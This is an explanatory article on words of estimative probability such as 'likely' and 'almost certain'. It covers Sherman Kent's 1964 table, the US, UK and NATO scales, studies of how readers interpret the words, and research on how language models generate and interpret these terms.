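# Words of Estimative Probability and the Calibration of Language Model Judgments

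## Probability words in intelligence estimates and in language model output

Words of estimative probability are words and phrases, such as "unlikely", "probably" and "almost certainly", that express how probable a judgment is. The term comes from intelligence work, where analysts have to give political and military leaders uncertain predictions about what foreign governments will do. Some governments now define these words as percentage ranges in official tables. In the US table, "likely" means 55–80%. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use the same words fluently because they are common in the text the models learned from.

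Whether probability words mean the same thing when a model writes them is now a practical question. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. No person took part in writing it, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Ellis also expects AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic software to help draft key judgments, as Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported. Key judgments state an estimate's main conclusions and are the sentences that most need a probability word.

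### What an intelligence estimate is

In *AI and expertise*, Martin, writing under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or walk around an enemy's missile site, so they delegate observation and interpretation to a service that can recruit human sources, intercept messages and take satellite photographs.

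In an estimate, an intelligence service makes judgments that go beyond the information it has collected. The most formal American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) ranks as the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative written assessment on national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* quotes a participant in the process who denied that these documents are predictions and preferred to call them "considered judgments as to the likely course of events".

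Intelligence estimates end in judgments because foreign governments hide some of the facts, and other facts do not exist yet, such as a decision that a foreign leader has not made. Analysts still have to reach a conclusion and indicate how sure they are of it.

### Sherman Kent's airfield, and his table

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967. His *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) begins with an officer reporting on a photo reconnaissance mission. The officer first points to a location on a map and says that it has a new airfield, whose longest runway is 10,000 feet. The second statement is that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. The third is that the Blanks, Kent's stand-in for an unnamed country, could easily lengthen the runways and use the field as a strategic base. The officer adds that it is possible they will or,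 if feeling bold, that they probably will.

The runway's length is as close to fact as intelligence gets, since the camera recorded it. Whether the field is military is knowable, but the officer is inferring it from the aircraft parked there and the look of the support buildings. Kent reckons that this evidence goes about 90 percent of the way to establishing the point, and "almost certainly" expresses the remaining doubt. There is hardly any evidence about whether the Blanks will lengthen the runways, and they may not have decided themselves. Kent complains that the most important passages in intelligence writing consist largely of judgments like those about the airfield's purpose and future, with few statements as firm as the runway's length, and that analysts were careless with the words that mark the difference.

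In March 1951, Sherman Kent's office issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was jolted, because he and his staff had read it as much lower. Kent then put the same question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had spent weeks agreeing on the wording. Their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

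Kent set out to build a chart with Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but soon decided this was foolish because the underlying information did not justify such fine distinctions and readers would not notice them. They then started over from the numbers, dividing the odds into five levels. The ranges in the last column come from Kent's margins.

| Phrase | Central value | Give or take | Range |
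|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points | 2–12% |

Kent's chart is less precise than it looks. No term covers probabilities between 12% and 20%, and his note to readers explains "unlikely" as one chance in four, although he lists it as a synonym of "probably not", which he puts at 30%. Kent probably would not have minded this imprecision, since he often used "about" when giving his margins of error.

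Kent's table has no row for "possible". He points out that any horse in a ten-horse race could possibly win, even one with three legs. He wanted to keep the word for important things whose odds nobody could estimate, and he forbade modifying it, as in "just possible", "distinct possibility" and especially "serious possibility".

Some of Kent's colleagues resisted. He called them "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets held that a writer on human affairs can convey only a general sense of things, and one of them accused Kent of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. They wanted to keep phrases like "may well", which Kent thought hinted at odds without stating them. They also argued that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that such readers will miss the exact meaning however carefully a mathematician chooses the word.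 Kent admitted that this was true and wrote that he deplored it.

The mathematicians also disagreed among themselves. Kent noted that photo interpreters had carefully defined their own terms, using "possible" where he used "probable" and "probable" where he used "almost certain". A reader of both kinds of report would have needed to know both sets of definitions. Kent gave up on printing his chart in the back of every estimate, and official scales appeared only decades later.

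Sherman Kent ends "Words of Estimative Probability" by advising analysts to first isolate the thing that needs estimating, then judge the odds as best they can, and only then choose a phrase from the chart to express that judgment.

### How a language model comes to write "likely"

The basic design of a language model does not guarantee that order. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability, called a token probability, for every token that could come next. The software picks one, often at random, weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text. This process repeats until the text is complete.

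The model acquires them in stages. In pre-training, developers run it over an enormous body of text and keep adjusting its internal settings so that it gives more probability to whatever token really came next. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the quantity to maximize as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and everything after the bar is the text before it. A model that does well on this measure will write "likely" in the places where people writing similar text would have written it. That includes all the people who used the word loosely.

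Post-training comes next, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as refining the model for use. One common method rewards responses that people prefer. A second program, trained on people's choices between responses, scores each new response, and the model learns to get higher scores. Another method applies to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and computer code. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives an example in which the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. "Almost certainly 42" and "possibly 42" would then get the same reward. The preference method does respond to wording, but it rewards wording that people like, and people can like a probability word without checking how often claims made with it turn out to be true.

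In an invented example used from here on, an analyst gives a model one report from a human source and two satellite images, and the model drafts this sentence: "State A will likely move two brigades to its border with State B within 30 days."

After writing "State A will", the model might have given "likely" a token probability of 0.5, "probably" 0.3, and the rest to other words. That 0.5 is the chance that "likely" comes next in the text, not the chance that the brigades move. "Likely" and "probably" make almost the same claim, so the split between them is mostly a matter of style. Multiplying the token probabilities across the sentence does not give the chance of a troop movement either. Sixteen words at 0.5 each come to about 1 in 65,000, even if the sentence calls the movement likely.

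Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, make the general point that token probabilities express uncertainty over ways of phrasing a claim. If a claim has many paraphrases, each may get a low probability even when the model would assert the claim every time. Token probabilities therefore differ from the uncertainty a person expresses by calling a vaccine likely to work, which is about the vaccine itself.

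An analyst can ask the model how probable the move is, and it will write a number, called a stated probability. The model generates this number as tokens, as it does words, and the number need not match anything else the model has computed. Many recent models also write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Such a model might write "about 70%" in its working and then choose "likely" to fit. The word would then stand for a number, much as Kent wanted, but one could still question the basis for the 70%.

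In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, as it rated its confidence in its own answers to trivia questions. At the line break right after the answer, before any request for a rating had appeared, they found a signal that influenced the rating. When they replaced the activity there with activity from a question on which the model had been unsure, its stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer had not changed. Six measures built from token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal activity at the line break explained 38%. The stated rating therefore seems to draw on some assessment of the answer that token probabilities capture poorly.

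Training can also deliberately link a model's stated confidence to its accuracy. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on about 10,000 arithmetic questions with its own answers, each labeled with how often it got that type of problem right. It learned to give confidence levels that remained moderately accurate on new types of problem. Oddly, when the levels were words, meaningless names worked slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". This suggests that the model learned how to use the words from the training examples rather than from their English meanings.

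Both experiments used short answers that could be marked right or wrong, and in both the model had to rate its confidence. The model wrote the "likely" in the brigade sentence without being asked for its confidence, in a draft about an event that has not happened. The wording doesn't show whether "likely" rests on a similar internal assessment or is there because sentences of this kind usually include it.

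### Four questions about the brigades

It is easy to ask whether the model's "likely" is any good and to mean one of four quite different things.

One question is what number the word conveys. An officer reading the brigade sentence might take "likely" to mean 60%, a minister might take it to mean 85%, and the model might give a different figure when asked. Kent had this problem with "serious possibility", and a table matching words to percentages can remedy it if people use the table. Researchers can study the question by asking people and models what probability they assign to the word, without waiting to see whether any troops move.

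Even a reader who knows exactly what "likely" means may ask whether it reflects the writer's own uncertainty. An analyst who privately puts the chance at 95% might write "likely" to avoid looking foolish later. A model has no private opinion to ask about, so *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) instead measures its internal uncertainty by how often it gives conflicting answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Suppose the analyst runs the same report and images through the model 100 times, and the brigades move in 52 drafts and stay put in 48. "Likely" would then overstate the model's confidence. Wording that matches the internal uncertainty is called faithful expression. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is what a model would get if its wording were unrelated to its confidence.

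A writer can report a judgment faithfully and still be wrong about the world. Calibration is whether such judgments prove true at the rate the word implies, and the brigade estimate alone cannot show this. If "likely" means about 70% and the brigades stay in barracks, that one failure is not evidence of poor calibration, since three in ten such judgments should fail. Testing calibration requires collecting many sentences like this one and counting how many prove true. Kent's table does not help with this, and *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a study of his career, concludes that his office's estimates were often wrong. Good calibration also does not show that the writer weighed any evidence. A model that put "likely" into every sentence about troop movements would be well calibrated if 70% of the movements happened.

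Finally, an estimate can be judged by how well the evidence in the file supports it. A 70 percent estimate based on one human source and two photographs is less secure than one based on a dozen independent reports, even if the two estimates come true equally often, because one new report could overturn the first. Kent's briefing officer based "almost certainly" on parked aircraft and support buildings, but he had almost no evidence for his guess about longer runways. A model's "likely" may also depend more on what armies usually do in its training text than on the three items the analyst supplied. If the human source turns out to have invented the report, the estimate loses most of its support, whether or not the brigades go to the border.

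## Official probability scales and how people read them

Governments introduced official probability scales to prevent misunderstandings like the one over "serious possibility". These scales match probability words to ranges of percentages, called bands. The scales differ between governments, and experiments have found that many readers do not interpret the words as the scales define them.

### The American scale

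US agencies took half a century to agree on numbers for probability words. In the 1970s, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a 1983 estimate of the Soviet space program that had its own five-step scale. After the agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programs, National Intelligence Estimates began to include a text box that ranked the words from "remote" to "almost certainly" without giving percentages.

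Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), introduced the percentages. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it in January 2015. It applies to all US intelligence agencies and gives analysts two sets of terms for the same seven probability ranges.

| First set | Second set | Band | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | 4 |
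| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | 15 |
| Unlikely | Improbable (improbably) | 20–45% | 25 |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | 10 |
| Likely | Probable (probably) | 55–80% | 25 |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | 15 |
| Almost certain(ly) | Nearly certain | 95–99% | 4 |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use terms from only one set. A report that mixes the sets must include a note explaining that the paired terms mean the same thing. The directive also forbids stating a likelihood in the same sentence as a confidence level, which rates the basis for the judgment.

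The bands have very different widths. "Likely" covers 25 points, so two analysts who put the chance of the brigade movement at 56% and 79% would write the same sentence about it. Neighboring bands share their end points, so an 80% judgment is both "likely" and "very likely", and the directive has no rule for choosing between them. The scale also stops at 1% and 99%, which discourages analysts from writing as if they were certain but leaves them without a term for rare disasters, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a nuclear weapon.

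The directive is less clear about whether an analyst may write "70%". While ODNI was revising it, Marchio described a proposal to let analysts use numbers. The final text requires a report to use "one of the following sets of terms" and prints the percentages as a third row under two rows of words. A reader could generously interpret that row as a third set, which would allow analysts to use percentages.

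ODNI has made two technical amendments to the directive since 2015. One gave more independence to the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias and politicization, and the other requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year. Neither mentions the scale. In July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' list of public directives, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still showed the 2015 directive with no successor, and ODNI's official list of the same name also includes it. The scale's seven bands therefore appear unchanged since Clapper signed the directive.

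### The same words in London and at NATO

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the Probability Yardstick, the scale British analysts use. It also has seven bands, but with gaps between them. NATO's 2016 intelligence doctrine uses a scale with only five bands, which *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces. The table below matches the closest terms.

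| Term | US | UK (approximate) | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote, remote chance | 1–5% | above 0 to 5% | no term |
| Very or highly unlikely | 5–20% | 10–20% | below 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% | 10–40% |
| Realistic possibility | no term | 40% to just under 50% | no term |
| Even chance | 45–55% | no term | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | 60–90% |
| Very or highly likely | 80–95% | 80–90% | above 90% |
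| Almost certain | 95–99% | 95% to just under 100% | no term |

The scales differ most on "highly likely". It means roughly 80–90% in a British report and more than 90% in a NATO report, so the two ranges do not overlap. The ranges for "highly unlikely" do not overlap either. An analyst who put the chance of the brigade movement at 85% would call it "very likely" in a US report, "highly likely" in a British one and only "likely" in a NATO one. A British officer reading the NATO report could reasonably take that to mean 65%.

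The gaps in the British scale look odd but may do little harm. If analysts round to the nearest 5%, every figure except 50% has a term. "Realistic possibility" stops just short of 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%, so a British analyst who thinks an event has a 50% chance has no approved term for it. Kent would also have disliked "realistic possibility" because he forbade modifying "possible".

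Meanings also change within one country. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) includes an older scale from Defence Intelligence, the British defense ministry's intelligence arm. On that scale, "unlikely" meant 15–20%, a range that is "highly unlikely" on the current yardstick. "Realistic possibility" started at 25%, where it now starts at about 40%. Anyone who searches a British archive for past judgments, or trains a model on them, would need to know which scale was in force when the analyst wrote.

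British officials also expect people outside government to learn these terms. Defence Intelligence publishes assessments of the war in Ukraine on social media and has posted a public explanation of phrases such as "realistic possibility". The office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) tells analysts in its common analytical standards to explain any probability wording that departs from the yardstick.

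### What readers take the words to mean

In 1964, the CIA's journal published Kent's article and, in the same issue, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey of how Kent's colleagues used the words. Wark collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. For each expression, respondents chose a probability from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, or marked the question as not applicable. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one and fewer than 20% of respondents marked the question as not applicable.

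Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed the test. The most common answer for "likely" was 70%, and 83% of analysts came within 10 points of it. For "almost certainly", it was 90%, and nearly everyone gave a similar answer. The test was lenient, since it counted readings of 60% and 80% for "likely" as agreement, but the results do show that Kent's "mathematicians" were not imposing numbers on words that had no numerical meaning. Only one of the 303 people who returned the questionnaire thought that no number suited any of the expressions, although Wark suspected that many objectors had not replied.

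"Possibly" failed, with only 53% of the analysts within 10 points of the most common answer, 50%. Most answers ranged from 10% to 80%. The answers of 50% are also hard to interpret, because when someone marked several adjacent numbers, Wark recorded their average. A person who thought the word covered everything from 10% to 90% was therefore recorded as answering 50%. "Serious possibility", the phrase that had caused the trouble over Yugoslavia, also failed, with 49% of analysts near the most common answer. Verbs that only imply a probability, such as "believe" and "suggests", failed too.

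Policy officers tended to assign lower probabilities than analysts did. They most often read "highly likely" as 80% and "undoubtedly" as 90%, while analysts most often read them as 90% and 100%. An official who had to act on a warning would therefore have taken it to mean a lower probability than its writer intended.

Ho and colleagues later had 34 Canadian analysts rate how well each probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, could stand in for a phrase, and compared the results with similar ratings from 27 British analysts. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, who read the English terms as a second language. The next table compares these results with Wark's and the US bands. The figures are the most common answer in the 1964 survey, the average best-fitting number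 for the Canadians and the British, and the median for the Dutch.

| Term | US band | US analysts, 1964 | Canadian analysts | British analysts | Dutch analysts and cadets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 1–5% | not asked | 23% | 17% | 30% |
| Very or highly unlikely | 5–20% | not asked | 19% | 18% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 20% | 31% | 28% | 30% |
| Even chance | 45–55% | not asked | 48% | 50% | 50% |
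| Likely | 55–80% | 70% | 69% | 74% | 70% |
| Very or highly likely | 80–95% | 90% | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Almost certain(ly) | 95–99% | 90% | 84% | 89% | 95% |

People in four countries have interpreted "likely" in much the same way over sixty years, but terms at the bottom of the scale have been less reliable. All three groups that saw "remote chance" put it far above 5%, and the Canadians and the Dutch placed it above "very unlikely" or "highly unlikely". Averaging explains some of this, because errors about a very small probability mostly push the average up on a scale that ends at zero, and the Canadian answers were widely scattered. The Dutch figure is a median, though, which a few strange answers cannot move much. Perhaps the word "chance" makes some readers focus on the possibility that the event will happen. These misreadings matter because analysts would most want a dependable term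 for small risks of very bad events.

The Dutch group also misread "realistic possibility." Their median was 60%, but the British yardstick puts the phrase below 50%, so they thought it meant that something would probably happen when it meant that it probably would not.

Individual readers also differ widely, which averages don't show. In the Dutch study, interpretations of "remote chance" ranged from 5% to 65%. Across all the terms, the gap between the highest and lowest interpretations averaged 64 percentage points.

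### Building a scale from what readers already think

If people will not learn the official meanings, a government could adopt the meanings that people already have. Ho and colleagues built such a scale from the Canadian ratings. Each analyst's ratings for a phrase trace a curve, called a membership function, which is high for probabilities that the phrase describes well and falls toward zero for those it does not describe. The researchers averaged the curves for each phrase and gave every probability to the phrase with the highest curve at that point. If $\bar{\mu}_w(p)$ is the average rating of probability $p$ for phrase $w$, then

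$$\text{band}(w) = \{\, p : \bar{\mu}_w(p) > \bar{\mu}_v(p) \text{ for every other phrase } v \,\}$$

The border between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" is thus where their two curves cross.

The British analysts' own readings fell inside the bands of the scale built from membership functions 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the US scale and 56% for the older British one. For most phrases, the British analysts agreed with the US scale more than with their own.

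In a similar exercise with terms from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), between 40% and 50% of British and Australian readings fell within the ranges of a scale based on American readers' answers, compared with about a quarter for the IPCC's own scale. The IPCC defines "very likely" as above 90%, but the American readers' answers implied a range that began at 75% or lower.

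Part of the improvement came from widening the extreme bands, since readers' estimates are more likely to fall within a wide band. A scale with one word for everything from 0% to 100% would get perfect agreement but give readers no information. When Ho and colleagues dropped the two most extreme phrases, the US scale did about as well as theirs, which suggests that its narrow end bands account for much of its poor score. Those bands match readers' interpretations poorly, but they let an analyst distinguish a 3% risk from a 15% one. The validation group was also small, with about 25 British analysts rating each phrase.

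The UK government says that academic research informed the yardstick's terms and ranges, and that they match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. The Dutch results for "remote chance" and "realistic possibility" suggest that the match is still poor for at least some readers whose first language is not English.

### Showing readers the scale

A government can also keep its scale and make sure readers see it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested ways of doing this on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Everyone read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, two for each of the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". Participants then gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the authors had in mind. One group saw only the words. A second could click on a link to the US scale,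 a third could see the term's range on the scale by moving the mouse over it, and a fourth saw the range in brackets right after the term.

The researchers measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official band. With $L$ and $U$ for the lower and upper ends, and the subscripts $r$ for the reader and $s$ for the scale, the measure is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\min(U_r, U_s) - \max(L_r, L_s)}{\max(U_r, U_s) - \min(L_r, L_s)} \times 100$$

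If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points (5–15%). Together they span 19 points (1–20%), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official band | Best estimates inside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Band on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
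| Band in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link failed mainly because people ignored it. Only 47% clicked on it at least once, and those who did used it for an average of two sentences out of eight. A scale on the last page of a report is probably no easier to remember than a link.

The overlap figures understate how well readers agree with the scale, because a range narrower than the band lowers the score even when it falls entirely inside the band. Mandel and Irwin point out that someone who reads "even chance" as 45–55% would score only 50% against NATO's 40–60%, though the two don't conflict. The share of best estimates inside the band avoids this problem, and by that measure a majority of readers agreed with the US scale without having seen it. Readers also varied much more over "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than over "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that negative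 phrases draw attention to an event not happening without naming that outcome, which allows more interpretations.

Mandel and Irwin also tested the numbers without the words. They showed NATO's scale to American and Canadian adults and then gave them an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. One version said it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive, or that half would die. Another added the scale's percentage band to the word, and a third gave only the band, such as a 60–90% chance. After excluding people whose lowest estimate exceeded their highest, they had 1,202 participants. Of these, 902 had seen the full scale, while the other 300 had seen it without percentages and received a forecast with only the word. Among those who had seen the full scale, 40% of people given only the word put their best estimate inside the right band, compared with 69% of those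 given only the band and 69% of those given both.

The median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both at or close to 50%, although participants had looked at the NATO table moments earlier. Nearly a quarter of those who saw only words answered exactly 50%, compared with 3% of those who saw only numbers. About one in nine of the word group gave 50% as their best estimate and roughly the same figure for the lowest and highest values. Mandel and Irwin take this as a sign that some people cannot translate a probability word into a number.

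This picture of ordinary readers is probably too pessimistic. In Wintle and colleagues' study, people who saw no scale put 59% of their best estimates in the right band, even though the US band for "likely" is narrower than NATO's. The forecast itself may have caused some of the confusion. It concerned *half* of the civilians, and a reader unsure what the question meant might well have answered "half". When Mandel and Irwin left out everyone who had answered about 50%, the medians for both words moved into the right bands. Numbers still had an advantage over words, though a smaller one, which agrees with what Wintle and colleagues found using different sentences and a different scale.

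Dhami and colleagues tested line darkness and line thickness as replacements for the words. Participants saw a chart in which lines connected twelve people to an insurgent group, and judged how likely each person was to be a member. The lines showed the probability through a word, their darkness or their thickness. The researchers measured how closely each participant's estimates rose with the intended probability, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Words averaged 0.80, darkness 0.77 and thickness 0.72. Only the difference between words and thickness was statistically significant. When the same item came up twice, participants repeated their estimate 84% of the time for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness.

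Dhami and colleagues tested pictures, but not numbers, because intelligence agencies have long resisted writing percentages. Their results suggest no obvious way for pictures to solve the problem with words. However, nobody had told the participants what the shading meant, so a chart with a key might do better.

### The year the Pentagon's analysts used percentages

One agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), did put numerical probabilities in its reports. In the early 1970s, officials in the Nixon White House and the Pentagon complained that intelligence reports hid their uncertainty. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, disliked phrases such as "hostilities possibly will", and his aide Anthony Cordesman pressed the agencies to quantify their doubts. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became director of the DIA in 1976, thought intelligence analysts could do better,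 since weather forecasters could use numbers.

Marchio describes the trial that followed. In January 1976 the DIA began printing percentages in selected reports to show how probable each judgment was, along with a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the source material. The reports included short notices on current events and some longer estimates, such as one on the military significance of Soviet-built facilities in Somalia.

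At the end of the trial, the DIA surveyed 750 readers of the notices, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, which they said increased their confidence in the information and in the DIA's judgment, but they cared little for the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgments in the notices. The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably continued in some form for two more years.

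Marchio found no document that explains why it ended, but he thinks the departure of its supporters mattered most. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Wilson's successor, Lieutenant General Eugene Tighe, had doubted that anyone could quantify uncertainty usefully. Outside the Pentagon, few readers had asked for numbers. When researchers at a CIA study center interviewed 97 producers and readers of intelligence in 1977, they found little concern about words like "probably", though the interviewees admitted the words did not mean the same to everyone. Nobody mentioned the numerical experiments as an example to follow.

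It is hard to judge the percentages from these results. Only 17% of the readers answered the DIA's survey, and people who liked the percentages may have been more likely to reply. The 1977 interviews covered a wider group, many of whom may never have seen a report with percentages. Both exercises recorded whether people liked the format, but not whether they understood judgments better or whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. Don Mathis, a DIA analyst who wrote notices in those years, told Marchio that the percentages had not always worked well, partly because the agency trained people too little and did not consistently track the judgments' accuracy. Without consistent tracking, the agency lost one of the best reasons for using numbers, which is that their accuracy can be checked.

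From 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes, the director of a Canadian intelligence unit, had analysts add a number out of ten to their words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues' summary of his account, staff resisted at first because the numbers might look like scientific measurements, but they got used to the practice and paid more attention to their judgments.

### Words or numbers

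The best argument for using words instead of percentages is that most intelligence judgments do not come from measurements. An analyst who reads one source report and two satellite images has no formula for turning them into a figure like 70%. The UK government says it prefers words for this reason, since "55%" would look more exact than the thinking behind it. Some analysts in the DIA's trial also warned that a percentage could make a hunch look more rigorous than it was.

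Words are also easier to produce, and officials are used to reading them. Mandel and Irwin favor numbers but concede that they could not recommend against words where ease matters more than clarity.

The objection that numbers imply false precision is weaker than it seems. An analyst can write "about 70%" or "between 60% and 80%", which makes the imprecision clearer than a word whose vagueness differs from reader to reader. A number can also record a personal judgment, though some writers who worry about false precision think it has to be a scientific estimate. Defenders of words sometimes add that many readers are bad with numbers, but Mandel and Irwin found that people with weaker numerical skills also followed the official scale less well, so putting words on a scale does not solve that problem.

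The main criticism of probability words is that they are ambiguous, and the experiments support it. Words can also imply advice. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some people read that a medical treatment had "some possibility" of working and others read that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". Almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment when they read "some possibility", although a separate group had given both phrases the same probability. This matters for intelligence analysts, who are supposed to inform policy without advocating it, because "there is some possibility that State A will accept a ceasefire" encourages talks more than "it is quite uncertain".

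Critics also say that words let analysts avoid accountability for wrong forecasts. If the brigades never move, an analyst who wrote that they "may well move" can still claim to have been right. In a 2011 report, the National Research Council urged US agencies to give numerical probabilities wherever possible, because analysts could not otherwise evaluate their accuracy over time. Some psychologists suspect that avoiding accountability is partly why writers like words. Several studies have found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers.

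An official scale partly addresses this second criticism, because it gives "likely" a meaning that anyone can check against events. But this only works if analysts have the scale in mind when they write.

Putting the band in brackets after the word helped readers in both experiments, and Ho and colleagues recommend combining words and numbers when the evidence is too thin for numbers alone. But the brackets can also mislead readers. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the brigades will move and writes "likely (55–80%)". The bracket only defines the word, but a reader may take it as the analyst's own margin of error and settle on the middle, about 68%. Mandel and Irwin would drop the word and let the analyst choose the range, so that "55–65%" would describe this particular judgment. The evidence about readers supports their proposal. However, nobody has shown that busy analysts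 would give informative ranges, and the DIA's experience suggests that this would take training and years of tracking their accuracy.

Some practitioners think even the present scale is too demanding. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the framework of Directive 203. Analysts wrote "likely" and "unlikely" without consulting it, and much of the best work went out in emails and phone calls, where nobody checked the seven-band table. The former analyst also sat through debates over "likely" versus "very likely" and thought they wasted the reader's time.

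The article exaggerates how fine the scale is. It criticizes 5-point increments, but five of the seven bands are between 10 and 25 points wide. The testimony about how analysts use the terms is more troubling, even though it comes from one person. If analysts use "likely" in its everyday sense, a reader who looks the word up in the directive will find a range, 55–80%, that the analysts did not intend.

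The author proposes four bands instead of seven, which would be easier to remember but would lose some accuracy if analysts can tell a 60% chance from an 85% one. One of the four is "possible" (30–50%), a word that Kent banned from his table and that Wark's analysts could not agree on. The author also suggests that analysts compare their judgments with a chatbot's, and tried this by giving ChatGPT the four bands and asking how likely Russia and Ukraine were to reach a peace deal, to which it answered "Possible (30–50%)".

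## What number a model attaches to a probability word

An official scale helps only if the writer and the reader both use it, and a language model can now be either. When a model summarizes an analyst's report, or turns several reports into a table of forecasts, it has to interpret the probability words in them. Researchers test how a model interprets these words by giving it one and asking for a percentage.

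Until recently, language models were bad at matching probability words to probabilities. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) gave models short scenes, each followed by a conclusion whose probability people had already rated. They tested whether a model scored the conclusion higher with a fitting probability word than with one at least 40 percentage points off. GPT-2 and RoBERTa, both from 2019, scored the fitting word higher 46% and 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Two researchers who did the task by hand got about 90%. RoBERTa reached 84% after training on examples, so even a small model could learn what the words meant, but training on ordinary text had not been enough.

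Later models can answer with a number, which allows a direct comparison with people.

### GPT-4's "likely"

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024; published in *npj Complexity* in 2026) compared several models with 123 people who had put numbers on 17 expressions in an earlier online survey. The researchers inserted each expression into short sentences, including one borrowed from Kent, "It is probably a military airfield." They then asked the model how probable it thought the statement was, as a number between 0 and 1.

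*When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, Ballon's account from the researchers' institute, reports that the answers of models and people differed significantly for 13 of the 17 expressions in the published version. In the 2024 preprint, the difference was significant for 11 expressions with GPT-3.5 and 12 with GPT-4. GPT-4's median differed from the respondents' by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "little chance" and "we doubt". The medians were identical for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

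*We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) explains that a model might use "likely" for 80% where a human reader would assume about 65%. Sileo and Moens note that the survey's median for "highly likely" was 90%, so GPT-4's was 90% too. Adding "highly" to "likely" therefore raised the probability by about 25 points for people but only about 10 for GPT-4. If an analyst changed "likely" to "highly likely" between two reports because a threat had grown, GPT-4's estimate would have risen by less than half as much as most people's.

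Kejriwal suggests that people draw on context and experience, while models may average over conflicting uses of a word in their training text. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the number for "likely" is too high, since an average over many people's usage should be close to the average person's reading. General ability doesn't explain it either, because the older GPT-3.5's numbers were closer to people's than GPT-4's were.

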